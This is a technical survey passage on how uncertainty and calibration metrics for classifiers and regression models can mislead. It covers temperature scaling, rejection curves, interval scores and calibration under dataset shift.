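| Model | Accuracy | NLL before scaling | NLL after scaling | Brier before | Brier after |
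|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| B | 85% | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

The Brier score ranks A above B even before scaling because it limits the penalty for a confident mistake. But scaling can still reverse the ranking. If A were right only 86% of the time, its Brier score would be 0.137 before scaling and 0.120 after, compared with 0.128 for B.

### Scoring models at their best temperature

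The order changes because temperature affects only the calibration part of the NLL. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls the rest refinement error, the score that remains after the best possible remapping of the model's outputs. For the Brier score, refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution. Model A has a calibration error of 0.14 and a refinement error of 0.33, while model B has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.42.

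Temperature scaling is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information about the outcome. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) concludes that, with two classes, any fall in NLL after temperature scaling comes entirely from lower calibration error, apart from sampling error. Adjusting the temperature may not remove all of the calibration error, so the NLL after scaling only estimates refinement error. Berta and colleagues proved that this estimate is exact for a linear classifier with two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape. If the classes are not equally common, the correction also needs an added constant.

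Ashukha and colleagues proposed comparing models by their calibrated log-likelihood, the average log-likelihood (the NLL with its sign reversed) at each model's best temperature. On ImageNet, they found a reversal like that between A and B. Test-time augmentation, which gives each network in an ensemble a differently cropped copy of the image, raised the accuracy of deep ensembles but worsened their raw log-likelihood. After temperature scaling, the augmented ensembles had a better log-likelihood than those without augmentation.

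Similar reversals occur between versions of a single network. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (*Post-Hoc Reversal*, 2024) trained networks to recognise 62 kinds of land use in satellite images, using several schedules for the learning rate (the size of each training step). After 50 passes through the data, applying temperature scaling changed which of two schedules had the better NLL. Reversals were most pronounced on datasets with many wrong labels, so comparisons on clean data may be less affected.

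Berta and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that its calibration and refinement errors reached their lowest points at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation NLL minimized neither error. Choosing the stopping point by NLL after temperature scaling gave a lower final NLL on image data, and usually on tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller tabular datasets were noisier.

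### Fitting the temperature without a validation set

Some standard datasets, including CIFAR-10, come with only a training set and a test set. Holding back training images to fit the temperature would leave a network with less training data than its published competitors. Fitting the temperature on half of the test set avoids this, but scoring on the other half alone makes the result noisier. Ashukha and colleagues reduce the noise with a procedure they call test-time cross-validation:

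1. Split the test set at random into two equal halves.
2. Fit the temperature on one half and compute the score on the other.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Do all of this for five random splits, and average the results.

The procedure uses test labels, but never scores an example with a temperature fitted on that example. It does give temperature scaling ideal conditions, because the fitting and scoring data come from the same source.

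### What the calibrated log-likelihood measures

Ashukha and colleagues found that the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy in their experiments was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it. If these are ordinary linear correlations, accuracy accounts for at least 90% of the variation in calibrated log-likelihood between models. In the Gaussian setting that Berta and colleagues analysed, error rate and refinement error always rank two classifiers in the same order, because both depend only on how well a classifier's weights align with the best possible ones.

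Outside that setting, the calibrated score can separate models of equal accuracy. A two-class model that is right 90% of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.90 has an NLL of 0.325. Another calibrated model with the same accuracy might assign 0.98 on half the cases and 0.82 on the rest, which gives an NLL of 0.285. The second model scores better because its confidence helps distinguish the answers that are more likely to be right. But if a new method improves both accuracy and calibrated log-likelihood, the higher log-likelihood alone isn't evidence of better uncertainty estimates, because it may only reflect fewer mistakes.

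### The out-of-the-box objection

A calibrated score also doesn't measure how a model behaves before anyone corrects it. If a hospital installs model A without fitting a temperature, answers given with 99% confidence will be wrong one time in ten. Some users have no labelled data for fitting a temperature.

Ashukha and colleagues concede part of this point. They say that the severe crops commonly used on ImageNet harm an ensemble's calibration, and that milder crops avoid the problem and are more practical for anyone who wants calibration out of the box. But they add that no ensemble is guaranteed to be calibrated without correction, and that severe crops followed by temperature scaling can perform much better. Wang and colleagues (2021), cited by Berta and colleagues, found that changing the training loss could improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. An improvement that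 disappears after recalibration still matters to someone who will never recalibrate, but an ordinary network can match it by fitting one number.

Comparing scores after temperature scaling makes sense when labelled data are available to set the temperature and resemble the data the model will be used on. Otherwise the raw score matters more. A study can report both scores, and the difference between them shows how much calibration error the temperature removed, which is 0.14 for model A and zero for model B.

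### Why AUROC cannot compare models on their own mistakes

Some applications only need to rank answers by confidence, so that a person can check the least trustworthy ones first. A common score for this ranking is the AUROC for misclassification, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

A model can get a higher AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot. Suppose model C classifies 100 items, gets 90 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model D gives the same answers and confidences, except that it gets ten more items wrong, each with a confidence of 0.5. Each of D's 80 correct answers ties with the original ten mistakes and ranks above the ten new ones, so its AUROC is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

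Ashukha and colleagues explain that each model creates its own classification problem, since different models make different mistakes. AUROC can still compare two confidence scores, such as largest probability and entropy, for one fixed classifier, because the mistakes are the same for both.

The problem has affected published results. ConfidNet adds a component that estimates the probability a classifier gives to the true class. Its developers reported a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues reproduced this advantage in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), but found that training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate. On a score that combines accuracy and ranking, dropout was ahead on both datasets, by a small margin on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on CIFAR-100.

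The objection doesn't apply to most tests of OOD detection. These tests count every foreign input as a positive case and every familiar input as a negative one, whatever the model predicts, so all models are scored on the same inputs and labels. Tests that use attacks to alter the inputs separately for each model are an exception. Jaeger and colleagues object instead that these labels are the wrong target if the aim is to catch errors. High confidence on a familiar image improves a model's score even when the model misclassifies the image.

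### Curves that reject uncertain answers

An accuracy-confidence curve plots the accuracy of the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used such curves to evaluate deep ensembles. The curves depend heavily on temperature. For example, a threshold of 0.95 keeps all of model A's answers before temperature scaling and none after.

An accuracy-rejection curve avoids most of this problem by discarding a fixed share of the answers, starting with the least confident, so every model answers the same number of items at each point on the curve. With two classes, changing the temperature has no effect on the curve because it doesn't change the order of the confidences, though it can change the order somewhat when there are more classes.

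Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the main score for detecting errors. Coverage is the share of items the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that AURC equals one minus the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, so the two scores carry the same information.

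Model C has an AURC of 0.100 and model D has 0.116, so C, the more accurate model, now scores better. Whether accuracy should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, aimed to judge confidence scores separately from the underlying model. It therefore used a relative AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking of a model's answers and 1 for a random one. This makes sense for a single classifier, but when used to compare models it has the same fault as AUROC and favors the less accurate one, giving D 0.53 and C 1.00.

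Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a fault in AURC itself. Their team included Jaeger, who had recommended it two years earlier. If an error is in position $k$ when $n$ answers are sorted from most to least confident, it adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{1}{j} \approx \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

to the AURC. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds 0.0075 and an error in 500th place adds 0.0007, about a tenth as much. A few very confident errors can therefore decide a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a method called Deep Gamblers had both higher accuracy and a better AUROC than a Monte Carlo dropout score, but a worse AURC. The difference came from a handful of its 446 errors, on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

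Their replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all items instead of the number of accepted ones. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The area has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is accuracy. The score always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed.

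| Model | Accuracy | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower) | Relative AURC (lower) | AUGRC (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 0.50 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| D | 80% | 0.75 | 0.116 | 0.53 | 0.060 |

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them, and repeatedly resampling the test data suggested that noise was not the reason. The choice of metric therefore matters in practice, but these results don't establish which ranking is more useful, since a hospital might have good reason to give extra weight to its most confident errors.

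Neither area reflects how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with right and wrong answers in the same positions have the same AURC even if one system's errors are far more serious. Another extension, in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), covers test sets that mix familiar and OOD inputs. It lets a system use two confidence scores with separate thresholds and takes the best pair of thresholds at each coverage. Adding a second score can therefore never make the result worse, which makes the measure optimistic.

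Even the precision of the arithmetic can affect a ranking. Softmax values very close to 1 round to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident answers. Jaeger and colleagues found that an accurate CIFAR-10 image classifier had an AUROC of 0.859 with standard 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the problem.

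### Likelihood for numerical predictions

In regression, where the model predicts a quantity, the usual proper score is again the NLL. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, an outcome $y$ costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Rescaling the predicted variance can reverse a comparison, just as changing the temperature can. A network with a root mean squared error of 1 that always predicts a standard deviation of 0.4 has an NLL of 3.13. A less accurate network, with an error of 1.5, that correctly predicts a standard deviation of 1.5 has an NLL of 1.82. Multiplying the first network's standard deviations by 2.5 lowers its NLL to 1.42 and puts it ahead. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives further examples, in simple and complex models, where the model with the better likelihood has the larger error.

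Likelihood also rewards accuracy in regression, as it does in classification. Gal and Ghahramani reported that Monte Carlo dropout matched or beat two earlier methods on likelihood for ten regression datasets. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) points out that dropout also had the lower prediction error on nine of the ten. The better likelihood may therefore come more from the predicted means than from the predicted variances.

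The score is also too sensitive to the tails. An outcome 30 standard deviations from the mean adds a penalty of about 450, enough to raise the average over 1,000 test points by 0.45. Such an outcome also distorts recalibration, because the best single factor for rescaling the variance is the mean of $(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. One such outcome among 1,000 otherwise well-described points would widen every standard deviation by 38%.

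In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed how large the effect can be. They trained an ensemble of five networks on a noisy wave with a gap in the training inputs, then tested it on the whole range. Its average NLL was 36.4, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution. The gap probably accounts for nearly all of the difference, since the ensemble came close to the true distribution's NLL on two similar problems without a gap. A very high NLL is a useful warning that a model can be badly wrong with high confidence, but we can infer little from it about the model's other predictions.

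The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is less sensitive to outliers. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than $z$. It is also a proper score. For a distant outcome it grows in proportion to the error, while the Gaussian NLL grows with the square. With a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 costs about 9.4 in CRPS and 51 in NLL.

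### Coverage and width

Interval coverage is easier to interpret. If a model gives a 95% interval for each prediction, about 95% of outcomes should fall inside. But coverage doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. A model of house prices could give every house the same interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of all prices, and have perfect coverage without distinguishing cheap houses from expensive ones.

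Average coverage can also hide errors that cancel out. If intervals contain every outcome for half the houses and 90% of outcomes for the other half, their average coverage is 95%. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, distinguish coverage for one trained model, coverage averaged over possible training sets, and coverage at each individual input. They estimated the last two by generating 500 training sets from known functions, which is impossible with most real data. Some methods predicted very well but gave uncertainty estimates that were far too high or too low.

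The coverage width-based criterion combines coverage and width. It multiplies the average width by a penalty when coverage falls below the target $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{CWC} = \text{width}\times\bigl(1+\mathbf{1}\{\text{coverage}<\lambda\}\,e^{-\eta(\text{coverage}-\lambda)}\bigr),$$

where width is relative to the range of the outcomes and the evaluator chooses $\eta$. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared regression scores on 26 datasets and found that they often contradicted one another, which would allow a researcher to pick a flattering one. They judged this criterion to be one of the two most dependable.

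The score doubles as soon as coverage drops just below the target, which would happen by chance about half the time even with a perfectly calibrated model. Intervals of zero width also score a perfect 0, however often they miss. The interval score, a proper score that Wibbeke and colleagues also tested, has neither problem. For a 95% interval, it equals the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

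They also recommended the expected normalized calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by predicted variance and compares that variance with the actual squared error in each bin. A model can score almost perfectly by giving every prediction the same variance, as long as it matches the average squared error, so this measure, like ECE, does not reward informative estimates.

### Does the variance follow the errors?

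Some studies instead compute the rank correlation between predicted variance and squared error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses it to measure informativeness separately from scale, because multiplying every variance by 100 doesn't change the correlation. For the same reason, the correlation can't detect even extreme overconfidence.

Its best attainable value also depends on the data. Errors are partly random, so even the true variances don't predict their size exactly, and if the noise is the same everywhere, the true variances are all equal and can't rank the errors. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against the measure and report correlations near zero even for the true distribution on all four of their artificial datasets. But on the dataset whose noise varies with the input, the true distribution should score about 0.5,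 so their figure of 0.03 may reflect a mistake in the calculation.

They recommend the area under the sparsification error curve, a regression counterpart of the rejection curve. It removes the most uncertain predictions step by step and compares the remaining error with the error left by removing predictions in a perfect order. But that perfect order is based on each model's own errors, and the score is divided by the model's own average error, so comparisons between models have the same weakness as with AUROC for misclassification.

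Pickering and Sapsis (2022), in *Structure and Distribution Metric for Quantifying the Quality of Uncertainty*, provide a case in which correlation and coverage point in opposite directions. They used ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, and compared a Gaussian process with an ensemble of ten networks on a simulated wave equation with nine training points:

| Score | Gaussian process | Network ensemble |
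|---|---|---|
| Correlation of variance with squared error | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 88% | 14% |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | 2.31 | −1.09 |
| Mean squared error | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Pickering and Sapsis conclude that the Gaussian process gives less informative uncertainty. The ensemble's variances are better at showing where its errors are large, but they are far too small, so its intervals miss the true value 86% of the time. Multiplying all the variances by a single factor could correct much of this without changing their correlation with the errors. Rescaling the Gaussian process's variances in the same way could not make them follow its errors more closely.

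## Does calibration on familiar data survive a change in the data?

Rescaling a model's probabilities or variances works only if the data used to choose the scale resemble the data the model is later used on. Often they don't, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car is driven in fog for the first time. In most experiments calibration gets worse under such dataset shift, and the method that was best calibrated on ordinary test data is often no longer the best calibrated on the shifted data.

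### The 2019 protocol

Ovadia and colleagues designed the test that many later studies follow. They trained models, then measured accuracy and calibration on test data that differed increasingly from the training data. Except on ImageNet, they tuned each method by its log-likelihood on held-out data from the same source as the training data, so no shifted data influenced the settings.

They compared an uncorrected network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks and variational Bayesian networks. They also tried cheaper versions of dropout and variational inference that treat only the last layer as uncertain. The data came from several fields:

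- Handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), which they rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. A separate set of letters served as OOD data.
- Photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which they altered with 16 corruptions, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. This gave 80 altered versions of each test set. Pictures of house numbers served as OOD data for CIFAR-10.
- Messages from 20 online newsgroups. The networks learned to recognise ten of the groups. Messages from the other ten supplied unfamiliar text of a similar kind, and sentences from a general corpus supplied text of a different kind.
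- Records of 37 million online advertisements (the Criteo dataset), where the task is to predict whether a user clicks. To imitate change over time, the researchers replaced some of the category labels in each record with random ones.

Each cell below holds the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE over all the altered versions of a dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
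|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Variational network | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | not tested | 0.254 / 0.254 / 0.254 |

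Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on the original photographs and on mildly altered ones, but its benefit shrank as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10 it cut the lower quartile of ECE by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%. It still beat no correction on photographs, but on the advertising data it was worse than no correction at each of the three quartiles.

Ensembles were best on the larger image shifts. Their upper quartile on ImageNet was 0.053, about half that of dropout, the next best method. An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size alone explained the result. Doubling the number of filters in the single networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. Ensembles kept improving slightly up to 50 members, but most of the gain came from the first five.

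The results for the other methods depend more on the dataset and the score. Variational networks had the lowest accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly altered ones. This advantage did not extend to larger problems, and the researchers could not get the method to work well on ImageNet or text. They also concluded that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling. On ImageNet, dropout had a better median ECE (0.043 against 0.072) but a worse median Brier score, here summed over the classes (0.754 against 0.726). A last-layer Gaussian process on corrupted CIFAR-10 did no better than the other last-layer methods.

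### Why averaging several networks helps

Averaging can lower confidence but never raise it above the members' average. If network $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_{mk}$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{mk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_{mk}.$$

The two sides are equal when all the members favour the same class. Suppose five networks choose between two classes, each with a confidence of 0.9. If all five answer "cat", the ensemble's confidence is also 0.9. If one answers "dog", the ensemble's confidence drops to (4 × 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.74. Networks trained from different random starts tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so the ensemble becomes less confident where its members are less accurate.

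This also suggests that ensembles can't help if their members always agree, and that they make calibration worse if the members are already underconfident. Both problems appear in later studies.

### Shifts that occur naturally

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested Bayesian methods and ensembles on six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. One task is to identify animals in photographs from cameras at new locations. Another is to recognise land use in satellite images from later years, where the model is scored on the region of the world where it does worst.

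Ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single models on the three image classification tasks, although they sometimes became underconfident when the single models were already well calibrated. On two text tasks, which used the pre-trained language network DistilBERT, ensembles brought almost no benefit. Every member started from the same pre-trained weights, and Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members all reached nearly the same solution. But the image ensembles also started from shared weights, so the network or the task must matter too. They tested only one language network, so the result may not hold for others.

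Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples stained in different laboratories. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and shifted data. Under shift, fitting a temperature to each network before averaging worked better than fitting one temperature to the average, but the reverse was often true on familiar data.

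Single networks showed a similar trade-off. Adding a few photographs of textures to the recalibration data improved calibration under shift on every task, even though the textures are unrelated to mammograms or tissue, but it worsened calibration on familiar data in several cases. This is probably because the textures push the fitted correction towards lower confidence on all inputs, which reduces overconfidence on shifted data but makes a calibrated model underconfident on familiar data.

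### Newer image networks

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested only networks that were fairly small by later standards. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Calibration still worsened under shift, but more slowly for vision transformers and another design without convolutions (the sliding filters of older image networks). Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

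Minderer and colleagues also found that the families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary images remained the best on shifted images. Ovadia and colleagues had found in 2019 that better calibration on ordinary data usually did not lead to better calibration on shifted data. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared ways of correcting the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. A temperature fitted on clean images contains no information about blurred ones, but a network that has learned more robust features may be better calibrated on both.

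Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older, less accurate vision transformer. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of the newer networks fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

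The newer networks' ECE fell because shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which cancels some of their underconfidence. Suppose a network is right on 86% of familiar images with a mean confidence of 77%, and on 70% of blurred images with a mean confidence of 70%. The gap between its accuracy and mean confidence shrinks from 9 points to zero. Temperature scaling on familiar images would raise the 77% to 86%, but it might also raise mean confidence on blurred images to 80%, 10 points above accuracy. Hekler and colleagues observed this harm at the highest corruption level, where temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 compared with the unscaled network.

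A fall in ECE under shift is therefore not evidence of better uncertainty estimates, since two errors may have cancelled out. Whether ECE falls also depends on the training data. After Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, corruption raised the models' calibration error, as it usually does.

### Satellite images in 2026

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied networks for satellite and aerial images. They searched 152 papers on such networks and found no calibration measure in any. They then tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had been pre-trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output, a common way of using such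 models.

The experiments used four classification datasets, with images altered by simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities. They also tested noise and blur on five datasets where the model labels every pixel. Each classifier's settings were chosen for accuracy on clean data, and 400 clean images per dataset were set aside for temperature scaling.

On clean images the satellite and everyday encoders were almost equal, with mean accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and mean ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Cloud worsened the satellite encoders' calibration more. The fairest comparison uses the two datasets on which all encoders received the same colour images. On those datasets, ECE rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.44 at cloud severity 3 for the satellite encoders, and from 0.024 to 0.25 for the everyday ones. Nearly all the encoders were overconfident.

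Pre-training on satellite images may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method, and networks for everyday photographs are often trained on artificially blurred or recoloured images. The satellite encoders' internal representations changed less when the images were corrupted, which might explain why their confidence stayed high. But one of these encoders, Panopticon, was among the least overconfident even though its representations changed little.

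#### Loss of ranking

The ranking of the encoders also changed. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

| Rankings compared (simulated cloud) | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean and severity 3 | 0.39 | 70% |
| ECE, clean and severity 3 | 0.07 | 54% |
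| ECE, severity 3 and severity 5 | 0.72 | 86% |

By severity 3, the clean ECE ranking was barely better than chance at predicting which of two encoders would be better calibrated. Swin-Tiny had the highest clean ECE of the 16 encoders (0.064) but the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09). Temperature scaling raised its ECE at that severity by 0.069, as expected if Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images, like the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested.

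Noise may partly explain why the clean ranking did not hold under cloud. The clean ECEs ranged only from 0.020 to 0.064, and three of the four test sets had about 1,000 images. With so few images, even a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE between 0.02 and 0.04, so some of the clean ranking was probably luck. Minderer and colleagues, who found that rankings carried over, had about 40,000 ordinary test images and considered accuracy and calibration together. The large ECEs under cloud are too large for this noise to explain, and the close agreement between severities 3 and 5 suggests that the ranking under cloud reflects real differences.

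#### Three attempted remedies

Temperature scaling had almost no effect at cloud severity 3. The mean ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the everyday ones.

Ensembles of five linear classifiers lowered the satellite encoders' ECE at that severity by about 0.04 on average and the everyday encoders' by less than 0.01. For the satellite encoder Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. This is a weak test of deep ensembles because all five members used the same fixed features, which limited how much their predictions could differ. The members of the 2019 ensembles each learned their own features from different starting points. Lehmann and colleagues also trained the ensemble members with a different optimisation method from the single classifier, which may explain some of the change.

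The last remedy replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The Gaussian process was also harder to train, and the researchers got stable results only after switching to a simpler, linear kernel. A model that is less confident about everything would show much the same trade-off. One could test whether the Gaussian process responds to cloud in particular by comparing it with a linear classifier whose temperature has been raised until its clean ECE is also 0.108.

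### How shift tests go wrong

Many studies still use artificial corruptions to represent real change. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) uses corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to test a new calibration method on shifted images. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, include corrupted CIFAR-100 among the tests of an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources. Corruptions are convenient because the labels are known and the researcher controls the strength. But a new scanner or a new region may change images in ways that blur and noise do not imitate. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a recalibration method that had performed best on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On their eight real shifts, it was no better than temperature scaling once both methods could use the same texture photographs.

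That comparison also showed that the method had an unfair advantage, because its developers had recalibrated it with OOD images, while the standard methods had used only familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore ran each method with and without the OOD images, and found that these images accounted for the improvement.

Tuning on the shifted data gives a larger advantage. A researcher who picks the temperature or dropout rate that works best on blurred images has fitted the method to blur, and the result is little evidence of how well it works on foggy ones. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this by fixing the strength of their training penalties in advance, based on familiar data. A less obvious leak can occur with the corrupted ImageNet images, which are altered copies of the ordinary test images. An image used to fit the temperature can reappear in blurred form in the test. Minderer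 and colleagues and Hekler and colleagues removed these copies.

Averages over severities and types of corruption can hide where a method works. On the advertising data, ensembles had a better Brier score than dropout until about 60% of the categories were random, after which dropout was better, so the comparison of their averages depends on how many severe shifts the researcher includes. Averaging across corruptions at one severity also mixes problems of very different difficulty. At severity 3, the mean accuracy of the satellite study's 16 encoders was 0.66 with motion blur, 0.34 with cloud and 0.15 with sensor noise. Plotting calibration against severity separately for each corruption avoids both problems.

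OOD tests can be too easy if the foreign data look nothing like the training data. In the newsgroup experiment, most methods were more uncertain about general sentences than about messages from the ten unfamiliar newsgroups. Only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about those messages than about messages from familiar newsgroups. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from ten kinds of bacteria and mixed in DNA from 60 others. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were right, a weakness that a high AUROC for telling animals from house numbers would not have revealed.

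Good results on out-of-distribution data don't guarantee calibration under milder shifts either. In the 2019 study, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of any method on images of house numbers, but ensembles were much better calibrated on strongly corrupted photographs. Raising the temperature increases entropy on all inputs, so researchers need to compare the entropy on out-of-distribution data with that on familiar data.

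### Falling accuracy or failing calibration?

Accuracy usually drops under shift, which makes proper scores worse even if the model stays calibrated. For example, a calibrated two-class model with a constant confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.048. If blur lowers both its accuracy and its confidence to 0.70, the model is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score rises to 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The reliability part of the Brier score isolates the effect of miscalibration, and it accounted for most of the deterioration in the advertising experiment.

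ECE is not affected in this example, but it can also mix accuracy with calibration when used to rank models. Suppose two networks keep a mean confidence of 0.9 on foggy images, while one's accuracy falls to 0.7 and the other's to 0.5. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.2 and 0.4. Neither network's confidence has fallen, so the gaps differ only because the accuracies do. Reporting mean confidence and accuracy separately shows this. The difference between these two numbers, which Seligmann and colleagues and Lehmann and colleagues call signed ECE (with opposite signs), needs no bins and distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

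The way researchers select test images can also make a network appear overconfident. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because one network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. Even a perfectly calibrated network misclassifies some of the images it labels with a confidence of 0.8, and on a test set made only of those mistakes it would have an accuracy of zero and an ECE of 0.8. ImageNet-A is therefore biased against ResNet-50 and probably against similar networks. Hekler and colleagues used it to compare older networks, including a ResNet-50, with newer ones, so the selection explains some of the older networks' poor calibration on ImageNet-A. Their results on ImageNet-V2 do not have this problem.

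Performance on changed data sometimes drops because of one component of the network. Seligmann and colleagues left a dataset of tissue images out of their main comparison because much of the drop came from batch normalisation, which relies on averages from the training data. If they hadn't checked the cause, they might have blamed the uncertainty methods.

### Why no method can be calibrated under every shift

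Better tests can't produce a method that works for every shift, because the same inputs could have different labels. Suppose a model answers a set of shifted inputs with an average confidence of $\bar{c}$. In one possible world all its answers are right, and in another they are all wrong. The training data and the shifted inputs are identical in both worlds, so any method must give the same confidences in both. The calibration errors are

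$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{all right}} = 1-\bar{c}, \qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{all wrong}} = \bar{c}.$$

They add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Collecting more training data or more unlabelled shifted inputs doesn't help, because both are the same in the two worlds.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this limit. Knowing the full distribution of the original data and the distribution of the new inputs isn't enough to estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. The estimate also requires an assumption about the shift that determines how the new inputs relate to their labels. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which either of two input features predicts the label in the original data, but only one still does in the new data. Nobody can tell which one without new labels.

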